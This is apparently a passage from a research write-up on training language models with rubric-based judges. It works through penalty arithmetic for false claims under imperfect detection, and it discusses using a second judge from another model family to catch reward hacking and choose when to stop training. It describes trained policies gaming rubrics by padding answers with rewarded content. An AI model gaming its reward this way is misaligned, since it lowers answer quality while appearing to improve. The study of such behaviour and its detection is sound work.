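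Penalizing each false claim is less drastic, but it only works on errors that the judge detects. Suppose a rubric adds 0.1 to the score for each thing an answer mentions, and one of them has a 20% chance of being false. If the judge catches every false claim, a penalty of 0.5 for each cancels the expected gain from that mention (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), and any larger penalty makes the mention lower the expected score.

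Now suppose the checker catches only 23% of false claims, the rough estimate for GPT-4 on single minor errors, and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The expected loss from the mention is then (0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.086, times the penalty. The penalty has to rise to about 1.16 to have the same effect. Then even a claim that is certain to be true loses an average of 0.058 to false alarms, more than half of what it earns. So a developer with a weak checker can't discourage guessing without also discouraging correct detail.

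This is a reason to improve detection before raising penalties. It may also help explain why adding absence-based criteria to a rubric might help less than expected, though none of the training studies varied the weight of these criteria while keeping everything else the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence-based criteria had 90% of the weight, so an obvious experiment is to train one policy on the original rubric and another on a rubric that gives more weight to avoiding false statements.

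Limiting length is simpler, but it barely improved the appropriateness of medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The policy still wrote the kind of content the rubric rewarded, only less of it.

### Knowing when to stop

A stronger training judge reduced the harm in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but stronger judges cost more. A developer might therefore train with a cheap judge and occasionally check the policy with a better one. *Rubric Dropout* uses such a check to detect reward hacking.

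The check can also show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward peaked a little over halfway through, so stopping there would have kept the better policy. The second judge should come from a different model family, because one from the training judge's family can miss most of the damage, as happened in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

A second judge that uses the same rubric can still miss the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three strong judges usually preferred the trained medical policy when grading with the rubric and the original model when grading without it. A developer who monitored only the rubric score would therefore have seen an improvement. The check has to include some grading without the rubric, with a separate question about whether the answer contains false statements.
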